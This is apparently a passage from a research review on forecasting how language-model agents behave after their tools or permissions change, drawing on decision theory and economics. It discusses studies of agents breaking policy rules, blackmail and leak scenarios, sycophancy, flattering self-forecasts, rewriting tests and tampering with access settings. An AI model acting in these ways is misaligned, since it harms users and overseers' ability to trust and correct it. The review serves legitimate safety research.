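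*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which studied an agent moving towards a goal on a grid, better shows which changes matter. The agent's behaviour held up when the researchers transformed the grid without making it harder, and when reaching the goal required an intermediate step. But it was sensitive to harder layouts and to irrelevant objects that looked like goals. A new tool could easily distract an agent in the same way as those objects, much as a weather tool changed how some of Paturi and colleagues' models answered general questions about the weather.

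The intentional stance can still work despite these problems, because it does not require perfect rationality or human-like desires. Dennett holds that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that whether it predicts well is an objective fact. He also holds that it can succeed while getting many details wrong. An agent's behaviour may fit several interpretations of its beliefs, but this does not matter for forecasting if they all predict the same choices. The forecaster only needs the behaviour to be regular enough for the stance to beat the baseline.

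*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of regularity in models whose goals didn't resemble people's. When people could choose which goals to practise, they explored gradually, and different people made different choices. Most of the five models either kept exploiting a single solution or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model varied little. A forecaster who assumed that the models wanted what people want would have done poorly, and would probably have done much better, at least on that task, by first watching a few runs of the same model.

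*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, goes further, arguing that the stance is practically indispensable for evaluating language models by their behaviour. That claim is too strong for success rates, because Ge and colleagues forecast them from agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties without mentioning goals. It is more plausible for choices the agent could not make in earlier runs, because there are no success rates to extrapolate.

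A forecaster can still use goals that depend on context if they know what the goals depend on. Suppose changing access settings lowers the blocked agent's utility by 0.5 when a request sounds urgent and by 3 when it doesn't. The agent uses the permission in 71% of urgent requests and 17% of the others, or 44% overall if the two are equally common. A single set of utilities would miss this difference and give a bad forecast for a team whose requests are nearly all urgent.

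The developer can check for this before adding the new tool, for example by estimating the utilities from the initial evaluations in some contexts and using them to predict the agent's choices in the other contexts, with the same tools. If those predictions are no more accurate than the agent's average rates, the utilities are unlikely to do better once a new tool also changes the options.

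## When past behaviour is enough and when a theory of the agent is needed

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much a forecaster can infer about an agent's goals from its choices, given unlimited data. Even then, the forecaster often can't rule out any of the agent's options once the environment changes.

### An agent with a hidden model of the world

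Bellot and colleagues assume that an agent takes the action from which it expects the highest utility, where utility ranges from 0 to 1. The agent bases its expectations on an internal causal model of how things in the world affect one another. This model needn't be a separate part of the system, as long as the agent behaves as if it had one. The forecaster can't inspect the model and sees only the situations the agent faced, the actions it took and the utility that resulted.

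An agent is grounded in an environment if it has accurate beliefs about what each of its actions would cause there. Long training by trial and error might produce such beliefs. A grounded agent is easy to predict in that environment, because the forecaster can work out from the data which action does best.

After a change in the environment, the agent is weakly predictable if the forecaster can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if only one action remains. To rule out an action, the forecaster has to show that the action would look worse than some alternative under every internal model that fits the data. Weak predictability may be all a developer needs. If the developer can prove that a coding agent won't delete files, what the agent does instead matters less.

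Bellot and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. The patients are of five equally common types, which the AI can't tell apart. The AI is grounded, so it knows that treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, and it chooses treatment 1. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at a healthy level. The table shows who recovers without that drug, and who would recover with it according to two possible internal models. In each cell, the first answer is for treatment 0 and the second for treatment 1.

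| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Without the drug | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | healthy | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| B | poor | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| C | poor | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| D | healthy | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| E | poor | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| **Share who recover** | | **40%, 60%** | **20%, 80%** | **80%, 40%** |

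Both models fit all the observed data. They agree on types A and D, whose blood pressure was already healthy. The data contain no patients of type B, C or E with healthy blood pressure, so the models can differ on those cases. An AI with model 1 would prefer treatment 1, while an AI with model 2 would prefer treatment 0. More data from the original patients would never distinguish the models, because the AI would have behaved the same way so far with either one.

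The same table limits what the AI could believe. With treatment 0, type D recovers, type A doesn't, and the other 60% may or may not, so the AI might expect anything from 20% to 80% of patients to recover. With treatment 1, the range is 40% to 100%. The AI's preference for treatment 1 is the recovery rate it expects with treatment 1 minus the rate it expects with treatment 0, which could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Its preference for treatment 0 is the reverse difference, which could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The forecaster could rule out a treatment only if the minimum preference for the other one were above zero. Both minimums are negative, so the forecaster can't rule out either treatment.

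### When the old data are enough

The general rule is Theorem 1 of the paper. Suppose the change fixes some circumstance at a particular value, as the drug fixes blood pressure. Let *w<sub>d</sub>* be how often the circumstance already had that value when the agent took action *d*, and let *m<sub>d</sub>* be the average utility in those cases. If the agent has no other information before it chooses, the forecaster can rule out action *d*\* if and only if some other action *d* satisfies

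*w<sub>d</sub>* *m<sub>d</sub>* > *w<sub>d\*</sub>* *m<sub>d\*</sub>* + (1 − *w<sub>d\*</sub>*).

The left side is the lowest utility the agent could expect from *d*, which it would get if utility is zero wherever there are no data. The right side is the highest utility it could expect from *d*\*, which it would get if utility is 1 there. The full theorem adjusts both sides for anything the agent observes before choosing.

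In the medical example, *w* is 0.4 for both treatments, and *m* is 0.5 for treatment 0 and 1 for treatment 1. With the same recovery rates, the forecaster could have ruled out treatment 0 if more than two-thirds of the original patients had had healthy blood pressure.

The theorem applies directly to some tool changes. Suppose an agent can answer a question from memory or use a search service that sometimes fails, and the developer plans to make the service fully reliable. In test runs where the service worked, searching gave the right answer 95% of the time, and answering from memory did so 60% of the time. The table shows what the agent could expect from each action after the change.

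| Search service worked in | Searching | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of test runs | 85.5% to 95.5% | 54% to 64% |
| 40% of test runs | 38% to 98% | 24% to 84% |

In the first row, the forecaster can predict that the agent will search. In the second row, the ranges overlap, so the forecaster can't predict the agent's behaviour from the data alone.

That seems too cautious, since most forecasters would assume that the questions asked during outages were much like the others and confidently predict that the agent will search. The assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the agent's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues show that the range narrows if the forecaster can assume that nothing unmeasured affects both the changed circumstance and the outcome. If the medical AI believed that patients on the drug respond like patients with naturally healthy blood pressure, it would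 expect recovery rates of 50% and 100% and choose treatment 1.

Data from several environments also help, by Theorem 2, and testing one part of a planned change can be enough to forecast how the agent will behave after the whole change. Suppose the developer plans to fix the outages and an out-of-date index together, and everything worked in only 40% of the ordinary test runs. That gives the second row of the table. The developer then runs extra tests with the service forced to work and the index left alone, and finds the index up to date in 90% of them. If the success rates are the same as before, these runs give the first row, and the forecaster can predict that the agent will search.

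An agent may also learn that something will change without learning how. By Theorem 3, the forecaster then can't rule out any action, whatever the earlier data. Each preference could be as low as −1, the worst possible value. Telling an agent in its system prompt that "some tools may behave differently" would put a forecaster in roughly this position. Partial information helps a little. If the AI and the forecaster know that 90% of the new patients will have the same blood pressure as types A and D, up from 40%, the minimum preference for treatment 1 among those patients rises to −0.55, but the minimum for treatment 0 stays at −1.

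### A new tool adds an action with no data

All these results assume that the forecaster has data on every action the agent can take. That assumption fails when the agent gets a new tool. Bellot and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their framework implies that if the forecaster has no data on the new action, the utility the agent expects from it could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose that, for the coding agent that needs a file it isn't allowed to open, reporting the problem is worth 0.7 on this scale and guessing the contents is worth 0.4. The developer is considering letting the agent change the file's access settings. Judging by its past behaviour, the agent's preference for doing so over reporting could be anywhere from −0.7 to +0.3, so the forecaster can't tell whether it would use the new permission. Ten thousand more runs without the permission wouldn't narrow that range.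 The forecaster can still predict from the old runs that the agent won't guess, provided the permission doesn't change the two old options.

To forecast that, one has to know roughly what the agent values and what it believes the permission will do. Suppose the agent cares only about reading the file, and believes that changing the settings will work somewhere between 80% and 95% of the time. Changing them is then worth 0.80 to 0.95, which is more than reporting is worth anywhere in that range. If the agent also dislikes tampering with settings, and this lowers the value by 0.3, changing them is worth 0.50 to 0.65 and the agent will report instead. The forecast depends much more on the size of that dislike than on exactly how likely the agent thinks it is to succeed.

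The medical example shows that uncertainty about an agent's goals or beliefs makes it harder to forecast even actions the agent has often taken. The table gives the minimum preferences once the drug fixes everyone's blood pressure.

| What the forecaster knows about the medical AI | Minimum preference for treatment 1 | Minimum preference for treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| It wants patients to recover and has accurate beliefs | −0.40 | −0.80 |
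| It wants patients to recover, but its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It has its own idea of recovery, which covers at least 90% of real recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Its idea of recovery could be anything | −1 | −1 |

The figures in the second row come from a random search, so they are approximate. In the last row, the AI's past behaviour can't be used to predict what it will do. An agent may well have learned a goal that correlated with the intended one in training, and the forecaster then needs evidence of how closely the two goals match.

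Real agents fit the framework imperfectly. It assumes that an agent always picks the action it thinks best, though Bellot and colleagues also give a version for agents that notice only differences above some threshold. They warn that the bounds may be unreliable where feedback matters, as it does for an agent that works in a loop and constantly reacts to the results of its own actions. An agent trained never to take certain actions, whatever the benefit, would be easier to predict than the theorems imply, as long as the training carries over to the new tool. That is worth checking, because Kovalenko and Redchych's office assistants lost much of their habit of asking for confirmation when their tools changed.

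### The change decides how much theory is needed

Not every forecast needs a theory of the agent. The economist Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that the amount of theory needed depends on the change being predicted. Economists now call the resulting advice Marschak's Maxim. As Heckman and Urzua put it in *Comparing IV with Structural Models*, researchers should choose methods by their ability to answer well-posed economic problems "with minimal assumptions".

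Suppose a monopolist sold 8,000 units a year when its product was untaxed, 7,000 when it paid a tax of €2 a unit, and 6,000 when the tax was €4. If the tax is now €2 and stays there, the forecast is 7,000. If it rises to €3, a line through the past figures gives 6,500. The forecaster doesn't need to know the firm's costs or what its customers would pay in either case.

Now suppose the tax has always been €2, so the only sales figure in the records is 7,000. To forecast sales at €3, the forecaster must know the firm's costs and the demand for its product, and assume that the firm maximises profit. If each unit costs €4 to make and the price in euros is 20 minus the number of thousands sold, the most profitable output at a tax of *t* euros is (16 − *t*)/2 thousand units. At €3, this is again 6,500 units.

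Forecasting the effect of a different kind of tax requires theory, even if the old tax has varied. A new 20% tax on profits, for example, shouldn't change sales, because the firm keeps 80% of its profit at every level of output, so the most profitable level is the same as before. Someone who had learned from the records that taxes reduce sales would forecast a fall.

If the developer has switched a shell on and off throughout testing, past results are enough to forecast its effect, as with the tax that has varied. A payment tool given to an agent that has only ever read files is more like the tax on profits. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) describes how James Heckman sorted policy questions similarly. Evaluating a past policy may need no theory beyond a statistical model. To carry a result over to a new setting, the researcher has to specify which parts of the theory stay the same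 there. Forecasting a policy that nobody has observed typically requires a much more detailed model.

Whatever the model describes must remain true after the change. Todd and Wolpin (2023) call this structural invariance and treat it as critical for evaluating an untried programme. For an agent, this means the goals and competences estimated with the old tools must still hold with the new ones.

### Old habits under new rules

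Lack of data is one reason a forecast from past behaviour can fail. Another is that the behaviour itself may have been a response to the old conditions. Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), about the large statistical models that economists used to advise governments. In simplified notation, such a model predicts the next state of the economy as

*y<sub>t+1</sub>* = *F*(*y<sub>t</sub>*, *x<sub>t</sub>*, *θ*, *ε<sub>t</sub>*),

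where *y<sub>t</sub>* is the current state, *x<sub>t</sub>* is policy, *ε<sub>t</sub>* is chance and *θ* describes how people behave, such as how much of an extra euro they spend. Economists estimated *θ* from past data, put in a new policy and read off the result. Lucas objected that *θ* reflects decisions that made sense under the old policy. If *λ* stands for the rules of policy, one should write *θ*(*λ*), because new rules lead people to decide differently.

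One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit that refunds part of the cost of new equipment. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such policies by assuming that firms expect any change to be permanent. But governments use the credit temporarily to stimulate a weak economy, and a firm that expects it to end next year has a strong reason to buy now. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the standard method implied. He assumed for simplicity that firms adjust within a year, and expected more realistic delays to reduce the figure somewhat.

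The argument applies to the chain-of-steps forecasts we used for success rates. Suppose the read-only coding agent's repairs are right 60% of the time, and a shell would let it recognise a bad repair and make up to three attempts. If the attempts are independent, the forecast success rate is 1 − 0.4<sup>3</sup> = 94%. But the agent may have been careful because it had only one chance. If it starts writing hasty drafts once it can test them, and only 40% of those are right, it will succeed in 1 − 0.6<sup>3</sup> = 78% of tasks. The shell would then raise the success rate by 18 percentage points, about half the 34 points the forecaster expected.

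An agent's behaviour can change for the same reason. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude requested passwords because it believed that access controls were in force and would stop anything improper.

Lucas's firms can revise their whole plan when policy changes, but a language model's weights stay fixed after release, so it can adapt only through what it reads and works out during a run. Some agents hardly adapt at all. Kim and colleagues' household agents kept producing invalid tool names after the tools changed, which no sensible plan would include. Lucas's critique should therefore apply most strongly to models that reason well about their situation, and less to those that act from habit.

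Lucas accepted that models based on past patterns had forecast well over short periods, when policy followed its usual course. He also thought forecasters could predict how people would respond to a new policy if both understood it in the same way, for instance because the government had announced a clear rule. By the same reasoning, someone forecasting an AI agent's behaviour ought to see the tool description and system prompt exactly as the agent will.

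Economists have since found cases where people keep responding as they did before a policy changed. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites work by Leeper and Zha and by Sims and Zha, who argued that if a change is modest enough, the public will take a long time to notice it and will carry on as before. An agent might likewise fail to notice a slightly higher limit on the number of searches, but it will notice a new tool if the scaffold lists it in the prompt.

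*Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) describes a way round the critique that works even if people notice the policy change. In a large family of economic models, one can evaluate a new policy using only a forecast under current policy and the measured effects of past policy shocks. But economists can measure the effects of only a few kinds of shock, such as temporary changes in interest rates, and their estimates are noisy. A developer is better placed because it can switch a permission on and off at random and measure the effect. It still can't learn the effect of a permission that nobody has yet switched on this way.

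### Which tool changes need a theory

The table sorts changes of tools by what a forecaster would have to assume.

| Change | Evidence available | What the forecaster must assume |
|---|---|---|
| The developer switches a familiar tool back on for familiar tasks | The agent's own results with the tool | The model, scaffold and mix of tasks haven't changed |
| The agent moves to a scaffold that other models have used | Other models' results in that scaffold | The scaffold suits this model about as well as it suits the others |
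| A familiar action gets new consequences, as when a search service becomes reliable | Runs in which the action already had those consequences | The other runs would have gone similarly, unless they were few |
| The agent gains a new kind of action, such as making payments | Its choices among the old actions | What it values, what it believes the tool does and how well it would use it |

The first row therefore requires no theory of the agent's goals and abilities. The second requires a statistical assumption but no view of what the agent wants. Results from Starace and from Li and colleagues show that this assumption can fail. In the third row, the forecaster has to know the agent's goal, although earlier results often make it plain. The theory supplies most of the forecast only in the last row.

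An agent's goals matter more for some forecasts than for others. A developer who wants to know how many more bugs an agent will fix with a shell can usually assume that it will try to fix them, and mainly has to estimate its competence. But predicting whether the agent will rewrite a failing test requires judging what it will do to make the tests pass.

Results from other agents can sometimes replace a theory. Suppose 30 earlier models received permission to delete files, and nearly all of them deleted something in 3% to 5% of runs. A forecaster could predict about 4% for the next model without considering its goals. The theorems don't exclude this, because they concern what one agent's behaviour reveals about that agent. The forecaster must still assume that the new model resembles the old ones, but models have differed widely in how they use the same tool. For a tool that no agent has had,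 no such results exist.

Even when a forecast needs a theory of the agent, that theory may be wrong. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, judged the record of economic models built on people's aims and constraints to be "at best, mixed". These models had produced few stable estimates, and many different models can fit the same data. Some economists responded by giving up on forecasting the effects of untried policies.

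The direct tests that Pathak and Shi describe gave mixed results. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of families' decisions using only the households that a social programme had left out, and its predictions tracked the programme's measured effects. Carrell, Sacerdote and West relied on past patterns instead. They measured how students' classmates had affected their results, then used the estimates to design groups meant to raise achievement, but the estimates did not adequately predict what happened. Peters, however, found that simulations based on economic models poorly predicted ticket prices after airline mergers.

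### Evidence that would count against this sorting

Two groups of forecasters could test whether past behaviour is enough when familiar tools are restored and a theory of the agent is needed when new kinds of action are added. Both groups would forecast a mixture of these changes using success rates, action counts and other models' results. The second group would also have to write down the agent's goals and abilities and derive its forecasts from them. If the distinction is right, the second group should do better on the new actions and no better on the familiar tools. If the first group did as well on new actions, over many models and tools, a theory of the agent would be unnecessary in practice, even though one agent's past behaviour can't in principle establish how it will use them.

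It would also count against the sorting if past results often failed to predict behaviour with familiar tools on familiar tasks, with the model and scaffold unchanged. Nobody seems to have reported this beyond the ordinary variation between runs, though Paturi and colleagues' experiment with a weather tool comes close. Several models gave many fewer correct answers to the same general-knowledge questions when the tool was added, even though they didn't need it and answering questions was a familiar action. The forecast for the blocked coding agent assumed that a new permission leaves the old options as they were, and the equivalent assumption was false in this experiment. A theory of goals would have predicted no better than past results, since being able to check the weather doesn't conflict with a goal of answering correctly. To predict the drop, a forecaster would have had to know the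 model's habits with narrow tools.

A forecaster who relies on a theory can check afterwards for a similar failure by re-estimating the agent's goals from its results with the new tool, much as Pathak and Shi refitted their models to families' new school choices. If the re-estimated goals predict new runs much better than the original ones did, the agent's apparent goals changed along with its tools, and the developer has less reason to trust them to predict its behaviour with the next tool.

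## How well models and analysts forecast agent behaviour

A developer could try to forecast an agent's behaviour without working out its goals, by asking the agent what it would do, having another model read its record, or consulting people who work with agents. Researchers have tested all three methods, but mostly without changing any tools.

### Asking the model, or looking at other models

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen ways to predict a language model's behaviour. Their nine evaluations cover behaviours such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. They tested twelve model configurations: six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each of these three with reasoning off and with low-effort reasoning.

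Each evaluation has several conditions, and the forecaster predicts how often the behaviour occurs in each. In the sycophancy test, for example, a condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Blandfort and Pawar tuned the methods on some of the conditions and scored them once on the rest, except that one evaluation had no tuning stage.

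The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across conditions. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measurements, and 0 if the two are unrelated or the forecaster predicts the same rate for every condition. As with rankings of agents, a forecast can score well even if every predicted rate is far too high or too low.

Even a perfect forecaster's predictions would usually have a correlation below 1 with the measured rates, because each rate comes from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent's true rates of rule-breaking average 50% across tasks, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and a tester runs each task eight times. The true rates have a variance of 0.09, and chance adds about 0.02 to the variance of the measured rates. The highest correlation a forecaster can expect is then √(0.09/0.11), or about 0.90. Blandfort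 and Pawar estimated this limit, called the noise ceiling, for each model on each evaluation. They left out cases where it was below about 0.71, because chance accounted for more than half of the variance in those measured rates.

The table shows average results on the held-out conditions. The average error is how far the predicted rates were from the measured ones.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation | Average error (points) |
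|---|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | +0.04 | 25 |
| The model's answer about itself, given its results on other conditions | +0.19 | – |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | +0.24 | 23 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | +0.28 | 24 |
| An outside analyst's forecast, given the model's results on other conditions | +0.30 | – |
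| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | +0.35 | 22 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 | 18 |

The models showed little sign of special knowledge about themselves. They did about as well when asked about AI agents in general, and the difference of 0.03 could be due to chance. The analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, is older than several of the models it was predicting, but it made better use of their records than they did. The frontier models' self-descriptions were not detectably more accurate than those of the smaller models.

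Models also give more flattering forecasts when asked about themselves. Given only a description, they predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful. A developer who has to ask a model for a forecast should therefore ask about agents in general.

Training a model on a record of its own behaviour can improve its predictions about itself, but Blandfort and Pawar found that the training also changes the behaviour. The retrained model's predictions may therefore partly describe how it behaved before the training.

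The most accurate method works without querying the model itself. It predicts that the model's rate in each condition will equal the average among other models, excluding other versions of the same model. This is a natural baseline wherever other models have already been tested. Adding the model's own answers in a weighted mixture didn't help; the mixture scored +0.56 on the tuning data, compared with +0.61 for the average alone.

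To forecast behaviour after a change of tools, the baseline requires other models' results with the new tools. A developer with an in-house payment tool would have to collect those results first. Even then, an average error of 18 points is too large for many decisions.

### The evaluations that involve tools

The average of other models did much worse in a simulated airline service desk from the benchmark τ²-bench. The agent has a policy of about 1,300 words and tools that can change reservations. A customer, played by another model, keeps demanding something the policy forbids. The software doesn't block forbidden changes. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the agent made one and how often it handed the customer to a human instead.

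The table compares these two measures with the other two agentic evaluations: PropensityBench and a set of scenarios in which an agent might blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die.

| Basis of the forecast | Forbidden changes | Handovers to a human | PropensityBench | Blackmail, leaks and deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model about itself, given a description | +0.01 | +0.08 | 0.00 | +0.19 |
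| Model about itself, given the test material | +0.11 | +0.22 | +0.06 | +0.18 |
| Model about AI agents in general, given the test material | −0.09 | +0.02 | +0.43 | +0.27 |
| Analyst, given the model's record | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.22 | – |
| Running the model on newly written scenarios | −0.05 | +0.25 | +0.11 | +0.56 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | −0.09 | +0.38 | +0.46 | +0.30 |

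The test material revealed less about the outcome here than in the question-and-answer evaluations, because it showed only the start of a run. The forecaster still had to guess what the customer would say, what the tools would return and how the agent would respond.

Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation across conditions is specific to each model. If the average of other models has correlation *r* with a model's behaviour and the noise ceiling is *C*, the model-specific share is

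1 − (*r*/*C*)<sup>2</sup>.

For example, a correlation of 0.45 and a ceiling of 0.90 give a share of 75%. The share was about 4% for accuracy on exam questions, since models tend to find the same subjects hard. For the airline agents, it was about 97% for forbidden changes and 69% for handovers.

The exact figures are uncertain because each model faced only seven airline test tasks, with eight runs of each. With seven tasks, a forecast with no predictive value would score above +0.75 or below −0.75 for one model in 20. Averaging over eleven models helps less than it would if they had faced different tasks. On the tuning tasks, the average of other models scored +0.32 for forbidden changes and +0.54 for handovers, so the drop to −0.09 may be partly chance. But even a correlation of 0.32, with a ceiling of 0.90, would leave 87% of the variation specific to the model.

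This matters for tool changes because a developer whose agent has never had a tool would naturally look at how other agents used it. Suppose half of those agents will wrongly cancel a ticket but never wrongly upgrade one, and the other half do the reverse. The average rate is then the same for both requests, so it doesn't help predict which one the next agent will grant. The developer needs evidence about that agent, but the methods that used a model's own record also did badly on forbidden changes. The model scored +0.15 when it read its own record, and the analyst scored +0.04.

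However, the study didn't vary the tools, so its correlations show how well each method predicted which requests would lead an agent to break the rules, not how much an agent's behaviour would change with a new tool. Predicting the effect of a new tool could be easier in some cases. If every agent starts making some forbidden changes once it can, other agents' results will at least predict the direction of the effect.

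Researchers could use the same airline desk to test the harder case by removing the agent's tool for reaching a human. Forecasters would then predict how many handovers would become refusals and how many would become violations.

For the blackmail scenarios, the best method was to have another model write new scenarios from a short description, run the target model on them and count its harmful choices. This method scored +0.56, but only +0.27 when the model writing the scenarios could also see the real ones. The new scenarios then copied the look of an email inbox but rarely recreated the pressure that led to harmful choices. A developer who simulates a new tool could make the same mistake by reproducing its interface accurately but not the situations that lead an agent to misuse it.

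### Forecasters trained for the job

The analyst in that study had no special training. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland trained models to forecast another model's behaviour from its reasoning trace, the text it writes before answering. From one trace, a forecaster predicts either how likely the model is to give the same answer if run again, or how much removing each part of the prompt would reduce the chance of that answer. To get the correct values for training, they ran the model ten times on each prompt and ten times on each shortened version. The prompts were word problems, logic puzzles and factual claims, and the model had no tools.

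Each forecaster started as a copy of the model whose behaviour it would predict. The table gives the rank correlations for the small model Qwen3.5-2B. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the same traces but were not trained on this model's behaviour.

| Forecaster | Repeating the answer | Effect of removing part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 | 0.522 |
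| GPT-5.4 | 0.224 | 0.417 |

The trained forecasters used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power that the two frontier models used. Levy and colleagues conclude that traces contain information that ordinary reading misses, but their results support this much better for repeated answers than for removals. In tests on a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, hiding the trace from the forecaster cut its score from 0.568 to 0.316 for repeated answers, but only from 0.723 to 0.714 for removals. For removals, the forecaster relied mainly on the prompt, the answer and training on how the model had responded to similar removals.

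The forecasters also depended on examples from the new setting. On datasets left out of training, they scored between 0.005 and 0.242 for repeated answers. After up to about 600 steps of training on each left-out dataset, they scored between 0.193 and 0.539. If an organiser withheld all results with the new tools, the forecasters would lack the examples needed for this extra training.

Removing a tool usually changes the prompt, as deleting a sentence from a word problem does, because the scaffold usually describes each tool there. Removing a tool also changes what the model can do and what results it sees for the rest of the run. The forecasters predicted changes in a final answer, not in actions such as deleting files. They could rate only text already in the prompt, so they could not assess a tool that a developer planned to add.

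*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied changes to a model's training data rather than to its tools or permissions. Its forecasters predicted whether further training on a given dataset would make a model noticeably more likely to deceive users, flatter them or misbehave in some other way. The test used datasets that were not in the forecasters' own training data, and models stronger than those in it. The study measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and the models had no tools.

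Frontier models did about as well as chance when they read the material and gave a probability. On a test set with equal numbers of yes and no outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time. A more structured method was right 69.7% of the time. It combined how often each kind of misbehaviour had emerged in earlier models, an AI auditor's ratings of the dataset, and the model's rate of misbehaviour before training.

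Chen and colleagues found that this approach also beat a forecaster that could see how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data. A developer could try the same approach for tools by combining evidence of how other agents' behaviour changed, a reading of the tool's description, and the agent's record with its old tools. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

### People's forecasts

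*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed set of human forecasts recorded before agents ran. In the study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days to answer them, and $3,000 each for model calls. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the agents' work. Twelve collaborators predicted what would happen before seeing any results. They knew the scaffold's details but not the research questions, and one skipped some of the forecasting questions.

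| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| The agent gets stuck in errors it can't resolve | 9 of 11 said yes | No, apart from one scaffold bug that the team fixed |
| The agent cherry-picks its results | 7 of 11 said yes | The team found no significant evidence of it |
| The paper has obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 said yes | Yes, both broke the page limit |
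| The agent takes a catastrophic action | 2 of 11 said yes | The team reported none |
| The paper earns at least a weak acceptance | Median probability 30% | No, the reviewers rejected both |
| The agent produces some findings of interest to the reviewers | Median probability 60% | Yes, in both papers |

Across the five yes-or-no questions, 32 of 56 answers (57%) were right. Most people underestimated both the agents' engineering ability and their honesty about their results. The study covered only two projects, both using the same model, and the researchers who ran it also judged most of the outcomes, so the 57% is a rough guide at best.

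Two-thirds of the respondents thought the scaffold's limitations might explain a failed run. Kirgis and colleagues later repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, changing both the model and the scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. This is some evidence against the scaffold explanation, though both scaffolds could have shared a weakness.

Other human forecasts concern models without tools. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. The researchers who discovered this surveyed people about what they expected before publishing the result. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told 80,000 Hours that the respondents in this small survey had not expected it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes the respondents as experts who found it highly unexpected. Neither account gives the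 share of forecasts that were correct. Researchers may also be more likely to run such a survey when they already have a surprising result, so well-known failures probably make people look worse at forecasting than they are.

Predictions that researchers register for their own experiments provide another small sample of forecasts. Of Starace's four hypotheses about scaffolds, one held, one held partly and two failed. In *Strangers to Themselves*, nine of thirteen predictions held and one held partly, but Blandfort and Pawar had based them on earlier results from the same evaluations and models.

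Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a single observation. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had done on another question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision. A statistical model fitted to the data predicted that people would change their estimate in 46% of cases after seeing a wrong answer and 32% after seeing a right one.

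That asymmetry could affect forecasts about tools. Someone who sees an agent fail at a simple shell command may also lose confidence in its ability to use a payment tool, although it may use that tool well. People can also become overconfident after seeing an agent succeed. Participants who saw Llama-2 70B correctly track the positions of football players became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical problem, which it got wrong.

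Vafa and colleagues also concluded that short interactions make people overconfident about larger models in high-stakes settings. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-4 scored worst of the eight models tested for a user who wants 99% confidence before relying on a model, but the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. They were also based on the statistical model's estimates of people's beliefs, and GPT-4 is long out of date.

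Analysts can also forecast a model's behaviour by testing it on past conversations. To forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour in ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues had it write the next reply in conversations from earlier models and counted the problems. Compared with assuming that each rate would stay the same, this method was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8. The method was therefore most useful when behaviour changed substantially, but a developer wouldn't know in advance whether it would.

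### Which forecasters have faced a change of tools

| Forecaster | Tested on agents | Tested on a change of tools |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, an analyst or the average of other models (*Strangers to Themselves*) | Yes | No |
| People who work on AI (Kirgis and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| Replies to old conversations (Williams and colleagues) | Partly, as some chats used tools | No, the model changed |
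| Estimated abilities of models and scaffolds (Ge and colleagues) | Yes | Partly, as scaffolds differ in their tools |
| Registered hypotheses (Starace) | Yes | Partly, as one scaffold had different tools |
| Forecasters trained on reasoning traces (Levy and colleagues) | No | No |
| Forecasters that read training data (Chen and colleagues) | No | No, the training data changed |
| People who have seen one answer (Vafa and colleagues) | No | No |

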